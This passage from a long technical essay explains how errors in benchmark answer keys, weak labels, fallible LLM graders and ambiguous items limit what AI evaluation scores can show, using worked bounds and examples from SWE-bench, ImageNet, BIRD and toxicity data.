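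*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) narrowed this range by having two language models judge whether each of the 500 tasks had overly strict tests, and flagging a task only if both models agreed that it did. On tasks whose status was already known, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified overall, but 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved and 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of them had solved.

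The same thing happens with images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test whose 50,000 validation images people have relabelled twice. By one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, the figure is 61%. Guo links the two rates by

θ = π × *c*/*f*,

where π is the share of wrong labels overall, *f* is the share of all images that every classifier fails, *c* is the share of wrongly labelled images that every classifier fails, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the failures. Here *f* is 3.8%, so *c* must be about 21%. For correctly labelled images the corresponding share is under 2%. Anyone who builds a "hard" benchmark by keeping what current models get wrong will collect bad labels in the same way.

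Discarding the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified turns the best score at the time, 80.9%, into a set from 77.2% to 96.8%. The best score six months earlier, 74.9%, becomes a set from 70.0% to 89.6%. These sets overlap, so there may have been no gain on the sound tasks, unlike on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, partly because of the faulty tasks and partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training.

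A second bias in auditing only failures is that the audit can only raise the score, because reviewers never see false passes. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests on SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the previously accepted solutions from the top 30 submissions. At that rate, a submission with 375 passes would lose about 75.

Aggarwal and Hu instead had a model loosen the strict tests, then regraded 2,186 failed solutions, of which 61% now passed. This would add between 33 and 60 solved tasks to each submission. They call these gains an upper bound, because loosening a test can also let wrong code through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed. The two projects used different methods, so their results can't simply be added together, but correcting a score only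 for strict tests could easily move it further from the truth.

### How far corrections have moved scores

The worst case assumes that every error favours the model or that every error hurts it. Several research teams have corrected an answer key and rescored systems, so we can check how close real corrections come to this worst case.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, studied benchmarks in which a system turns a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They found errors in 52.8% of a 498-question subset of BIRD, a popular benchmark. One annotation equates "grades 1 through 12" with "K-12", which includes kindergarten. They then sampled 100 questions from the larger development set, corrected 48 of them and ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions.

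With 48 faulty items out of 100, a score could in principle move by 48 points either way. On average, the corrections turned 16.4 failures into passes and 8.0 passes into failures, for a net gain of 8.4 points. About half of the corrected questions did not change a system's result. The largest relative gain was 31% (a system called CHESS, from 62% to 81%), and the largest relative loss was 7% (another system, from 56% to 52%).

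Some systems lost passes because they had made the same mistake as the annotator. Two of the second system's lost passes were for queries that, like the official answers, omitted an instruction to ignore duplicates. Jin and colleagues also reworded some of the questions and reran the systems, so their figures reflect those changes as well as the new answer key.

The net changes were modest compared with the worst case but very uneven. Some systems moved as many as nine places in the ranking. The ranking on the corrected questions correlated only weakly with the original ranking (0.32, where 1 means identical).

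*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to the limit. The study corrected a test in which a system chooses the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. Variants of GPT-5.5 disputed the recorded answer on 363 of 4,917 items, and three lexicographers reviewed those items without seeing the recorded answers. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, leaving 4,861. The systems' answers stayed fixed, so every change in score comes from the corrections.

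| System | Original key | Key after a 2022 correction | Key after the lexicographers' review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| SANDWiCH, a specialised system | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

The 211 new labels could change a score by at most 4.3 points, and GPT-5.5 gained 3.8. This is partly because the lexicographers could only change labels that GPT-5.5 had disputed. That selection doesn't fully explain the gains, since Claude Fable 5 came out after the items were chosen and still gained 3.3 points. SANDWiCH lost 0.9 points. It was ahead of both language models on the original key but is about ten points behind them on the newest one.

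Philippov and colleagues decline to turn their 211 corrections into an error rate for the whole test. They reviewed only the 363 most suspicious items and kept the old labels on the other 4,554. The SWE-bench Verified audit calls for the same caution.

ImageNet falls between these two cases. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. With the new labels, accuracy rose by at most 1.2% for conventional classifiers trained on ImageNet and by 5% to 6% for language models that accept images. The new scoring is also more generous, because a third of the images show objects from several classes and any of those classes now counts as correct. The conventional classifiers probably gained less because they had learned from training images with similar labelling errors.

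Correcting an answer key can change the marks on many answers but barely change a model's accuracy. In part of the ImageNet-Hard benchmark, Guo accepted only the classes that the relabelling had found in each image. A quarter of the best model's original errors were then marked correct and an eighth of its original successes were marked wrong. These changes added about nine points and removed about eight, so its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. When Guo accepted the old labels as well as the new classes, which removes no false passes, the same model gained 8.0 points.

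In most of these cases, corrections changed scores by much less than the worst-case limits allowed, because some errors had raised scores, others had lowered them, and many had no effect. The exceptions were strong models on a test where other strong models had identified the errors. It is therefore reasonable to expect the best models' true scores to fall in the upper part of the feasible set. This is much less reasonable for an older system trained on the same kind of labels.

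### Detecting wrong labels from the pattern of answers

Comparing the results of many models can reveal errors in an answer key. Better models are normally more likely to be marked right, but when an item's label is wrong, they are more likely to be marked wrong because they find the real answer.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a detector. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it describes the chance that a person of a given ability answers a given question correctly. Their version is

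P(marked correct) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *h*)).

Here θ is the model's ability and *h* is the item's difficulty. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and *a* sets its steepness. The floor *c* is the chance that a very weak model's answer is marked correct, for instance because it guessed, and the ceiling *d* is the chance for a very strong model.

Land and Bikel first estimated the ability of 114 models from items that fitted the general pattern. They then fitted a curve to each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, which makes the curve fall as ability rises. If the falling curve fits the results better, the detector flags the item.

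The method flagged 874 of about 21,000 items across seven benchmarks. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Among the 200 items with the strongest signal, 95% had wrong labels. A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagree with the answer key, reached 91.5%, so most of the signal comes from strong models disagreeing with the key.

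That is also the method's main weakness. If strong models share a misconception, a correct label looks wrong. The reference labels only partly guard against this, because GPT-5.4 set them by weighing the judgments of several strong models. Items on which every model gives the same answer provide no information to the detector, and Land and Bikel left about 1,700 of them out of the fit.

The list is a good place for human reviewers to start, but it gives a poor value for *b*. If 3% of the roughly 18,000 unflagged items are also faulty, the detector has found about 700 bad items and missed about 550. An evaluator who discarded the flagged items and treated the rest as sound would get a feasible set that is too narrow.

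### When auditing beats bounding

Calculating the bounds takes a minute, while an audit requires experts. The bounds are enough when every value in the set supports the same conclusion, as with progress on SWE-Bench Pro. Sometimes an outsider can only calculate the bounds, because the developer has not published the answers or the key.

When the feasible set is too wide to settle the question, a small random audit can narrow it sharply. Suppose a model passes 8,000 of 10,000 items and about 8% of the scores are wrong. The feasible set runs from 72% to 88%. Experts then check a random 400 items and find 24 false failures and 8 false passes. The net correction is 16 in 400, or 4 points, so corrected accuracy is 84%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. The audit narrowed the range from 16 points to about 5 because it measured how far the two kinds of error cancel out, which can't be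 worked out from the total number of errors.

Checking every failure and a random sample of passes can take less work than checking a random sample of all items. Suppose another model passes 9,700 of the same 10,000 items, and experts check all 300 failures and find that 180 are false. Correcting only those would raise the score from 97% to 98.8%, but auditing only failures always biases the score upward. If the experts also check 500 random passes and find 10 false, about 2% of all passes are probably false too. The corrected score is then 96.9%, plus or minus about 1.2 points, slightly below the original.

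*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) presents a method that chooses each item for review by how much correcting it is likely to change the final score. The intervals for the score remain valid whenever the auditors stop, so they can continue until the result is precise enough. In the paper's experiments, reaching a given precision usually took far fewer checks than with other methods that have the same guarantee.

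AI has made it cheap to screen a benchmark for errors. The agent that Jin and colleagues built to find errors in BIRD cost $0.44 per question, so screening all 1,534 development questions would cost about $675. It caught 86% of the errors that an earlier team of experts had reported, and 83% of its flags were correct. Human review is still the expensive part. Dan and colleagues needed 23 engineers and 404 hours to review 200 flagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

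Auditors also make mistakes. The two relabellings of ImageNet put the share of wrong labels at 11.1% and 15.7%, and they agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images. Volkov and colleagues had to revise their class definitions and guidelines repeatedly because annotators kept finding cases the rules did not cover.

Failed attempts by better models can also reveal faults that a careful reading misses. Dan and colleagues studied the failed attempts of strong coding agents and found 39 suspect tasks that an earlier comparison of instructions and tests had missed. An audited score therefore still needs a value for *m*, though a much smaller one. If the auditors of a 1,000-item test think they may have missed up to ten wrong scores, a corrected accuracy of 84% should be reported as 83% to 85%.

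## Evaluation without an answer key

Sometimes evaluators have no answer key. A company may lack the time to label the cases its models handle every day, or the tasks may be too hard for anyone to judge. The models' answers still provide some evidence about their accuracy, because two models that contradict each other cannot both be right.

### What disagreement rules out

Suppose two classifiers each answer yes or no on 100 items and disagree on 30. On each of those 30, exactly one of them is right. On the other 70, they are either both right or both wrong. If they are both right on *k* of the 70, their correct answers add up to

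30 + 2*k*.

Since *k* can be anything from 0 to 70, their accuracies sum to between 30% and 170%. At least one classifier is therefore at most 85% accurate.

The feasible set here consists of pairs of accuracies. The two accuracies can't differ by more than 30 points, and if the first classifier is right about everything, the second is exactly 70% accurate. But either classifier alone could have any accuracy from 0 to 100%. If the two had agreed on every item, they would be equally accurate, but they could both be right every time or both be wrong every time.

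With three or more possible answers, two classifiers that disagree can both be wrong, so the lower limit falls to zero. The upper limit of 170% still holds.

Labelling just the 30 disputed items would show which classifier is more accurate. If the first is right on 20 of them and the second on 10, the first is 10 points ahead, regardless of the correct labels for the other 70. But these 30 labels can fail to show which classifier has the higher F1 score, as *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) explains.

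### Counting the possible evaluations

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops this reasoning into a "logic of unsupervised evaluation". The method lists every result a classifier could have achieved and removes those that contradict the classifier's observed answers.

Take a classifier that labels ten items "a" or "b". Three numbers describe its performance: how many items are truly a, how many of those it labelled correctly, and how many of the true b's it labelled correctly. Before we see any answers, there are 286 possible combinations. For a test of *Q* items the number is

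(*Q* + 1)(*Q* + 2)(*Q* + 3)/6.

Now suppose the classifier answered "a" four times and "b" six times. It cannot have more than four correct a's or more than six correct b's, which leaves 210 combinations. Many of these are still impossible because their numbers do not add up. If *x* of its a's and *y* of its b's are correct, then the other 6 − *y* items it called b are really a's. The number of true a's must therefore be

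*x* + 6 − *y*.

The values of *x* and *y* determine the third number. There are five possible values of *x* (0 to 4) and seven of *y* (0 to 6), so 5 × 7 = 35 combinations remain.

The reduction is much greater on longer tests. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) calculates that a test of 1,000 items has more than 167 million possible evaluations, and that the classifier's answers reduce them to about a quarter of a million. But the answers barely constrain accuracy. The 35 combinations in the small example include one with no correct answers and one with ten, so the classifier's accuracy could still be anything from 0 to 100%. This is because accuracy depends on the sum of *x* and *y*, while the answers fix only their difference for any assumed number of true a's.

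Outside knowledge about the mix of labels helps more. If we know that six of the ten items are truly a, then *x* must equal *y*. Since *x* is at most 4, the classifier gets at most eight answers right, so its accuracy cannot exceed 80%.

### An alarm for unreliable graders

Corrada-Emmanuel uses the same logic to check graders. The user sets a minimum accuracy that every grader should reach on every label. A program then goes through every possible mix of right answers. If no mix lets every grader reach the minimum, at least one grader has fallen short, and the program raises an alarm. There are no false alarms, provided that the items have right answers.

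The demonstration uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a grader reads two chatbot responses, a and b, and picks one or calls a tie. One grader was GPT-4, and the other was the majority view of the people who created MT-Bench. The creators chose a 5 times, b 10 times and a tie 10 times. GPT-4 chose a 4 times, b 18 times and a tie 3 times.

According to the paper, these tallies would set off the alarm for any requirement above 46%, but that figure is too low. Suppose the right answers were 6 a's, 15 b's and 4 ties. The creators could then have been right on 5 of the a's, 10 of the b's and all 4 ties, and GPT-4 on 4 of the a's, all 15 b's and 3 of the ties. Neither grader would fall below two-thirds on any label. The tallies are therefore only enough to prove that at least one grader scored two-thirds or less on some label. The same example undermines the 50% alarm reported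 in a shorter paper, Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025).

Both graders did badly when judged against human experts' votes. The creators agreed with the experts on only 25% of the comparisons where the experts chose *a*, and GPT-4 agreed on only 14% of the experts' ties. An alarm set at 50% would have missed both failures, because the tallies also fit an answer key on which both graders would have done well.

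When the alarm does sound, the user still can't tell which grader is at fault, or whether the problem lies in the test. Human experts agree on about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons, so some of the items may have no single right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that anyone who builds an answer key from the votes of disagreeing experts should report the highest accuracy the experts could all have had. If two experts agree on 80% of yes-or-no questions, they cannot both have an accuracy above 90%. This limit is a more useful warning than the agreement rate, which many readers would find reassuring.

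An evaluator can also treat a doubtful answer key as another grader. If the alarm goes off only when the key is included, either the key or one of the graders does not meet the required standard. But the alarm will not detect a mistake that the key and all the graders share.

### Fréchet bounds and weak labels

The limits on how far two events can overlap are called Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. If the events have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

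max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of two models that check claims and wrongly accept 10% and 5% of the false ones. The share of false claims that both accept could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.5%, a tenth of the maximum. The lower limit matters when the error rates are high. Two models that accept 70% and 60% of false claims must accept at least 30% of them in common.

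*Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues, 2023) uses these bounds to evaluate classifiers when only weak labels are available. Weak labels are cheap guesses from keyword rules, crowd workers or other models. An evaluator can observe how a classifier's decisions relate to the weak labels, and a statistical model called a label model estimates how the weak labels relate to the true ones. Together, these two relationships restrict the classifier's accuracy to a range of possible values, though neither gives it directly.

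Suppose a spam filter processes 1,000 comments, and the weak label is whether a comment contains a link. Of the 400 comments with links, the filter flags 320, and the label model estimates that 360 are spam. Of the 600 without links, the filter flags 30, and the label model estimates that 60 are spam. Among the comments with links, at least 280 (320 + 360 − 400) and at most 320 are both flagged and spam. Among those without links, between 0 and 30 are both. The filter therefore caught between 280 and 350 spam comments.

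This one unknown number determines all four of the usual metrics. The filter flagged 350 comments in total, and 420 are spam.

| Metric | Using totals only | Using the link rule as well |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23% to 93% | 79% to 93% |
| Precision | 0% to 100% | 80% to 100% |
| Recall | 0% to 83% | 67% to 83% |
| F1 score | 0% to 91% | 73% to 91% |

A crude rule narrows the sets a great deal here because it splits the comments into one group that is mostly spam and another that is mostly honest. If the weak labels fully determined the true labels, each set would shrink to a single point. With more than two classes or many weak labels, Maia Polo and colleagues find the limits by convex optimization, a standard method for finding the largest and smallest values a quantity can take under constraints.

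The sets can be wrong if the label model is wrong. If 280 of the comments with links were spam, rather than 360, the filter's accuracy could be as low as 71%, which is outside the set in the table. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the error in the limits is at most proportional to the error in the label model, but an evaluator with no true labels can do little to measure that error.

Tests of the method used data sets with true labels, which were hidden from the calculation of the bounds. For a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics, the bounds on accuracy were 42% to 90%, and the actual accuracy was 76%. On SemEval, a text data set with nine classes, the bounds were 36% to 70%, and the actual accuracy was 56%. Both ranges contain the actual accuracy, but they are wide. The tests also still relied partly on labels, because the share of each class came from the true labels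 of the training data.

Poor weak labels make the bounds useless. In another experiment, Maia Polo and colleagues used three different prompts to ask Meta's Llama 2 model whether YouTube comments were spam. Bounds based on its answers were too wide to be informative. Adding five good weak labels narrowed and raised the bounds, but adding random labels did not.

The bounds can also help choose between classifiers. On a set of tennis videos, picking the classifier with the highest lower bound gave an F1 score of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for picking by performance on 100 labelled examples. On news stories the two methods tied at 0.77. But picking by the label model's own estimate did almost as well (0.75 on tennis), so these results are not a strong reason to compute the bounds.

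Few later studies, if any, seem to have applied the method. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach. It considers every assignment of label probabilities that fits what is known about the weak labels, such as limits on their error rates, without assuming that the errors are independent. The lowest and highest values among these assignments give an interval for the share of items in any group that have a given label. If a system is more than 90% sure of a group of labels but the interval for that group is 50% to 70%, those labels should not be treated as correct.

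### Using contradictions to certify shared errors

The methods so far cannot detect a mistake that every model makes. Gorbett and colleagues catch some of these mistakes by asking about pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." A model that accepts both statements is wrong about one of them, and we can tell this without knowing which one is false. If two models each accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake.

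Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs. In 10 pairs, both models accept the false statement, and in 6 of those 10, both also accept the true one. An evaluator without labels can count those 6 pairs and conclude that the models share an error on at least 6% of the false statements. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. That model's answers are consistent, so without labels they look the same as correct answers.

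The upper limit is the share of pairs in which the models accept at least one statement in common. If they do so in 90 of the 100 pairs, the feasible set for the rate of shared errors runs from 6% to 90%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that both limits are sharp, so no analysis of the unlabelled answers can narrow the set without an assumption about which statements are true.

They tested this on 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using four data sets. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the median pair of models shared errors on 32.9% of false statements, and the lower limit certified from contradictions was 20.6%. The upper limits were far less useful. Their medians ranged from 71% to 94% across the four data sets, although the models shared errors on only 2% to 33% of false statements.

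Contradictions accounted for 71% to 98% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the data set, partly because many of the models tend to say yes to everything. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for that tendency, the proportion fell to between 30% and 78%. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Probes trained on both halves of each pair rarely contradicted themselves, so contradictions accounted for only 5% to 39% of their shared errors on three of the four data sets.

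The lower limit is therefore least informative for the most consistent models, which are the ones people most want to use as checkers. It also holds only for well-formed pairs, because if both statements in a pair are true, two models that accept both have made no mistake.

### Assuming that errors are independent

Evaluators can get a single estimate from unlabelled answers if they assume more. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of doctors who had assessed the same patients, when nobody knew the right assessments. They assumed that the doctors erred independently given the truth, meaning that once a patient's real condition is known, one doctor's mistake doesn't help predict whether another doctor made the same mistake.

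A simplified version shows how much work this assumption does. Suppose three classifiers answer yes-or-no questions, and any two of them agree on 82% of the items. Assume that all three have the same accuracy *p*, whichever answer is right, and that they err independently. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.82.

The solutions are 90% and 10%. If we also assume that the classifiers do better than chance, their accuracy is 90%.

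Suppose the classifiers are still equally accurate, but their errors may not be independent. Each pair disagrees on 18% of items, and every two-to-one split produces two disagreeing pairs, so the classifiers split on 27% of items and agree unanimously on 73%. Each classifier's accuracy is 91% if the majority is always right and 9% if it is always wrong. The feasible set therefore runs from 9% to 91%, and the estimate that assumes independence is near the top. If all three gave the same wrong answer on 20% of the items and the majority was right on the rest, each would be 71% accurate, with exactly the same agreement rates.

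Language models are likely to share misconceptions because they learn from much of the same text. Álvarez and colleagues list training on overlapping data as one reason that sources of weak labels depend on one another. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors also cluster on claims that are hard for every model, such as popular misconceptions. They cite 2025 work by Kim and colleagues in which pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to 9.2% of questions on one large collection of benchmarks and 17.7% on another. They also cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli, which found that a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

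Choosing models from different developers does not eliminate shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models with one kind of probe, errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But both models in a cross-family pair still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another kind of probe, cross-family pairs shared slightly more errors than same-family pairs.

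Gorbett and colleagues also tested the Dawid–Skene method directly. Two models cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes, so their rate of shared errors should not exceed the lower of their two estimated error rates. On film reviews, judging by the models' text answers, the true rate of shared errors exceeded this limit for 51 of 78 pairs. On short factual statements, where the models made few mistakes, it did so for 9 of 105 pairs.

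Chen and colleagues point out that the Dawid–Skene method can't produce a single estimate unless the graders' errors are independent. They rely instead on graders with error rates measured against known answers.

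## Graders that make mistakes and questions with several defensible answers

Evaluators often use a language model as the grader because people cannot check every output. The grader makes mistakes, so the share of outputs it passes can differ from the share that are correct. To calculate the correct share from the share passed, we need to know how often the grader errs, and we cannot learn that from its verdicts alone.

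### Why more verdicts do not help

Chen and colleagues have a very short proof. Suppose several graders judge each output, perhaps several times each, and we record the whole pattern of verdicts, such as "pass, pass, fail". Let θ be the share of outputs that are truly correct and *p*(*r*) the share that receive pattern *r*. Then

*p*(*r*) = θ × *f*₁(*r*) + (1 − θ) × *f*₀(*r*),

where *f*₁(*r*) is the share of correct outputs that receive the pattern and *f*₀(*r*) is the share of incorrect outputs that do. We observe only *p*. Now suppose that correct and incorrect outputs receive every pattern equally often, so that *f*₁ and *f*₀ both equal *p*. The right-hand side then equals *p*(*r*) whatever the value of θ. Every true rate from 0 to 1 fits the data perfectly.

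In this scenario, the graders cannot tell correct outputs from incorrect ones at all. This is unlikely for good graders, but their verdicts cannot rule it out, because graders can agree because they make the same mistakes. Adding graders or rewording prompts doesn't rule it out either, since this only makes the pattern of verdicts longer and the proof works for patterns of any length.

The evaluator needs a figure for how well the grader separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. Assuming only that correct outputs receive at least as many passes as incorrect ones does not help, because the two could receive equal numbers.

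### Bounds from a calibrated grader

Calibration supplies that figure. People establish the truth for a sample of outputs, then measure the grader's sensitivity (the share of correct outputs it passes) and specificity (the share of incorrect outputs it fails). Call these *s* and *t*. The share of all outputs that the grader passes is

*w* = θ × *s* + (1 − θ) × (1 − *t*).

Suppose we know only that *s* is at least *a* and *t* is at least *b*. The second term cannot be negative, so *w* is at least θ × *a*, and θ is at most *w*/*a*. For the lower limit, *s* cannot exceed 1 and 1 − *t* cannot exceed 1 − *b*, so *w* is at most θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*). Rearranging this gives the other half of

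(*w* + *b* − 1)/*b* ≤ θ ≤ *w*/*a*,

cut off at 0 and 1.

If a grader passes 80% of outputs and has a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 80%, the true share of correct outputs lies between 0.6/0.8 and 0.8/0.9, or 75.0% to 88.9%. It is 75.0% if the grader passes every correct output and a fifth of the incorrect ones. It is 88.9% if the grader rejects a tenth of the correct outputs and every incorrect one. Both cases are possible, so the bounds are sharp.

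If the sensitivity is exactly 90% and the specificity exactly 80%, the standard correction gives a single value:

θ = (*w* + *b* − 1)/(*a* + *b* − 1) = 0.6/0.7 = 85.7%.

The feasible set is therefore 14 points wide only because the sensitivity and specificity are given as minimums. Chen and colleagues use only minimums, but a calibration sample can also provide maximums. If the sensitivity is between 90% and 95% and the specificity is between 80% and 85%, the feasible set narrows to between 80.0% and 86.7%.

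Repeated prompts become useful once the grader is calibrated. Suppose the grader judges each output five times, and each output's score is the share of passes. Calibration shows that correct outputs score at least 0.7 on average and incorrect ones at most 0.3. When all the outputs are ranked by score, a true rate of 60% is feasible only if the top 60% average at least 0.7 and the other 40% average at most 0.3, since no other way of dividing the outputs separates the scores better. In a simulation with a true rate of 65%, Chen and colleagues got a feasible set of 38.3% to 81.2% from the overall average score, and 47.9% to 78.4% from the full distribution of scores.

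Evaluators can also use a calibration sample to estimate how often outputs with a particular pattern of verdicts are correct. If three graders unanimously pass 60% of outputs, and at least 95% of such outputs are correct, then at least 57% of all outputs are correct. But the 95% depends on how common correct outputs were in the calibration sample. An evaluator who tries many patterns and keeps the one with the tightest bound also needs calibration figures that hold for all of them at once.

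### When calibration fails to carry over

The bounds hold only if the grader's accuracy on the new outputs matches the calibration. This assumption can easily be false, because a grader calibrated on a weak model's obvious mistakes may miss a stronger model's subtler ones. If the specificity in the example is really 60%, the true rate could be as low as 66.7%, well outside the set the evaluator reported.

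This problem can't be detected from a single grader's pass rate. The two limits always lie on either side of *w*, so the set is never empty, however wrong the calibration is. A second grader may reveal the problem. If another grader with the same minimum sensitivity and specificity passes 60% of the same outputs, its feasible set is 50.0% to 66.7%. This does not overlap with the first grader's set of 75.0% to 88.9%, so at least one of the calibrations must be wrong.

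The safest calibration sample is a random selection of the new outputs, which also gives a direct estimate of the true rate to compare with the bounds.

### What a vote count loses

Chen and colleagues tried the method on data from *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (2024). Three models labelled 1,000 responses as toxic or not, and experts had judged 65.0% of them toxic. θ is the share of responses that are toxic, and a model's sensitivity is the share of toxic responses that it flags.

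| Verdicts used | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Feasible share of toxic responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 79.5% | 87.1% | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 66.2% | 84.9% | 39.1% to 73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 86.3% | 15.6% to 78.9% |
| Number of flags only | 43.9% (average) | 60.1% (average) | 86.1% (average) | 34.8% to 73.1% |

An evaluator who keeps each model's verdicts can use the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. Both come from GPT-4, and they give a set 20.9 points wide. An evaluator who stored only the number of flags per response could not separate GPT-4's verdicts from those of Claude-2, which missed two-thirds of the toxic responses, so that set is 38.3 points wide. The reduction in width came entirely from knowing which verdicts were GPT-4's, and using the full pattern of all three models' verdicts did not narrow the set further.

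These figures are based on treating the measured sensitivities and specificities, which were estimated from a finite sample, as exact minimums. When Chen and colleagues used lower confidence limits instead, the feasible set widened to 46.8–74.4% with separate verdicts and 30.8–78.8% with the vote count.

For another 28,194 responses, the data had only vote counts. Applying the same averages gives a feasible set from 55.4% to 100%, so the counts put no upper limit on toxicity. The models also clearly behaved differently on these responses. In the first group, the three models unanimously flagged 26.2% of the toxic responses and 4.3% of the others, so no mixture of the two could have more than 26.2% unanimous flags. In the larger group, 44.4% of responses had three flags. The bounds may still be valid, because they require only minimum accuracy and the models may have caught more of the toxic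 responses. But the standard correction, which needs exact rates, would put the share of toxic responses at 103%.

### Items without a single right answer

The calculations so far assume that every response is either toxic or not, even if nobody knows which. But some items have more than one defensible label, and *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes two reasons why. An instruction can be ambiguous because it gives too little context to show what the speaker meant, or vague because it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

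Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that people and models have trouble with the same texts. They took classification tasks from 14 political science studies and gave 100 texts from each to 13 language models and three human coders, who all used the same written rules. In the seven studies where the people agreed most, the models' agreement with one coder averaged 0.89 when the other two coders agreed and 0.66 when they did not. A model that contradicts a human label has therefore not necessarily made a mistake.

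Clearer rules can remove some of the ambiguity. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one study, agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For texts that remain ambiguous, they propose "ambiguity-aware bounds", which count each one as 0 for the lower limit and 1 for the upper. Suppose that of 1,000 chatbot answers, 700 are clearly helpful, 180 are clearly unhelpful and 120 could defensibly be labelled either way. The share of helpful answers is then between 70% and 82%.

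People need not read every item to find the ambiguous ones. Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among several models as a rough guide, then correct it with a random sample that people have read. Suppose the models' disagreement marks 1,000 of 10,000 answers as ambiguous. People read a random 500, of which the models had marked 50, and judge 60 to be ambiguous. Each answer in the sample stands for 20, so the corrected total is

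1,000 + 20 × (60 − 50) = 1,200,

and the bounds are 12 points apart. When in doubt, the readers should call an item ambiguous. Calling a clear item ambiguous only widens the bounds, but missing an ambiguous one can make them too narrow.

Nakamura and colleagues applied the bounds to a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. They judged 24 of 200 randomly chosen speech passages ambiguous. In one borderline passage, the speaker called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" but did not mention the Security Council, whose authority is part of the study's definition. Across all 4,525 passages, different defensible labels could reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Two methods that gave every passage a single label produced much more precise estimates but did not show that the sign could change.

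### Not knowing the answer and not having one

Ambiguity-aware bounds use the same arithmetic as the bounds for missing outcomes, but the range has a different meaning. If 120 grades are missing because a server crashed, exactly one value in the range is the model's true score, and grading the outputs would find it. If 120 answers are defensible either way, there is no single true score, and the range shows how much the score depends on choices that the definition of "helpful" leaves open. Narrowing that range requires a more precise definition rather than further study of the answers. The new definition makes the estimand more specific, and whoever chooses it has to defend it.

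*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) similarly distinguishes two reasons why a model may not be perfectly reliable. The task may lack information that somebody could supply, such as further tests for a medical diagnosis, or it may have a subjective element with no fixed value, as in creative writing, which no extra context can settle.

Whether averaging makes sense depends on whether each text has one right label. If it does and the coders are unsure of it, an analyst can repeatedly pick one coder's label at random for each text and treat the variation in the results as uncertainty. Nakamura and colleagues point out that this does not work when several labels are defensible. The average is then a new quantity that depends on how much weight each interpretation receives.

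Some cases seem ambiguous only because information is missing. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) describes a hypothetical instruction to label comments as toxic or safe that does not mention sarcasm. The comment "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic if sarcastic attacks count and safe if only literal insults do. If the writer of the instruction intended one of these readings, asking them would settle the question. Collecting more labels from a model would not settle it if the model would give the same labels whichever reading the writer intended.

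Anahtarci shows that this limits the accuracy of anything trained on the labels. If the two readings disagree on 10% of comments, a classifier cannot be more than 95% accurate under both, however many labels it learned from. For the same reason, two experts who disagree on 20% of yes-or-no questions cannot both be more than 90% accurate.

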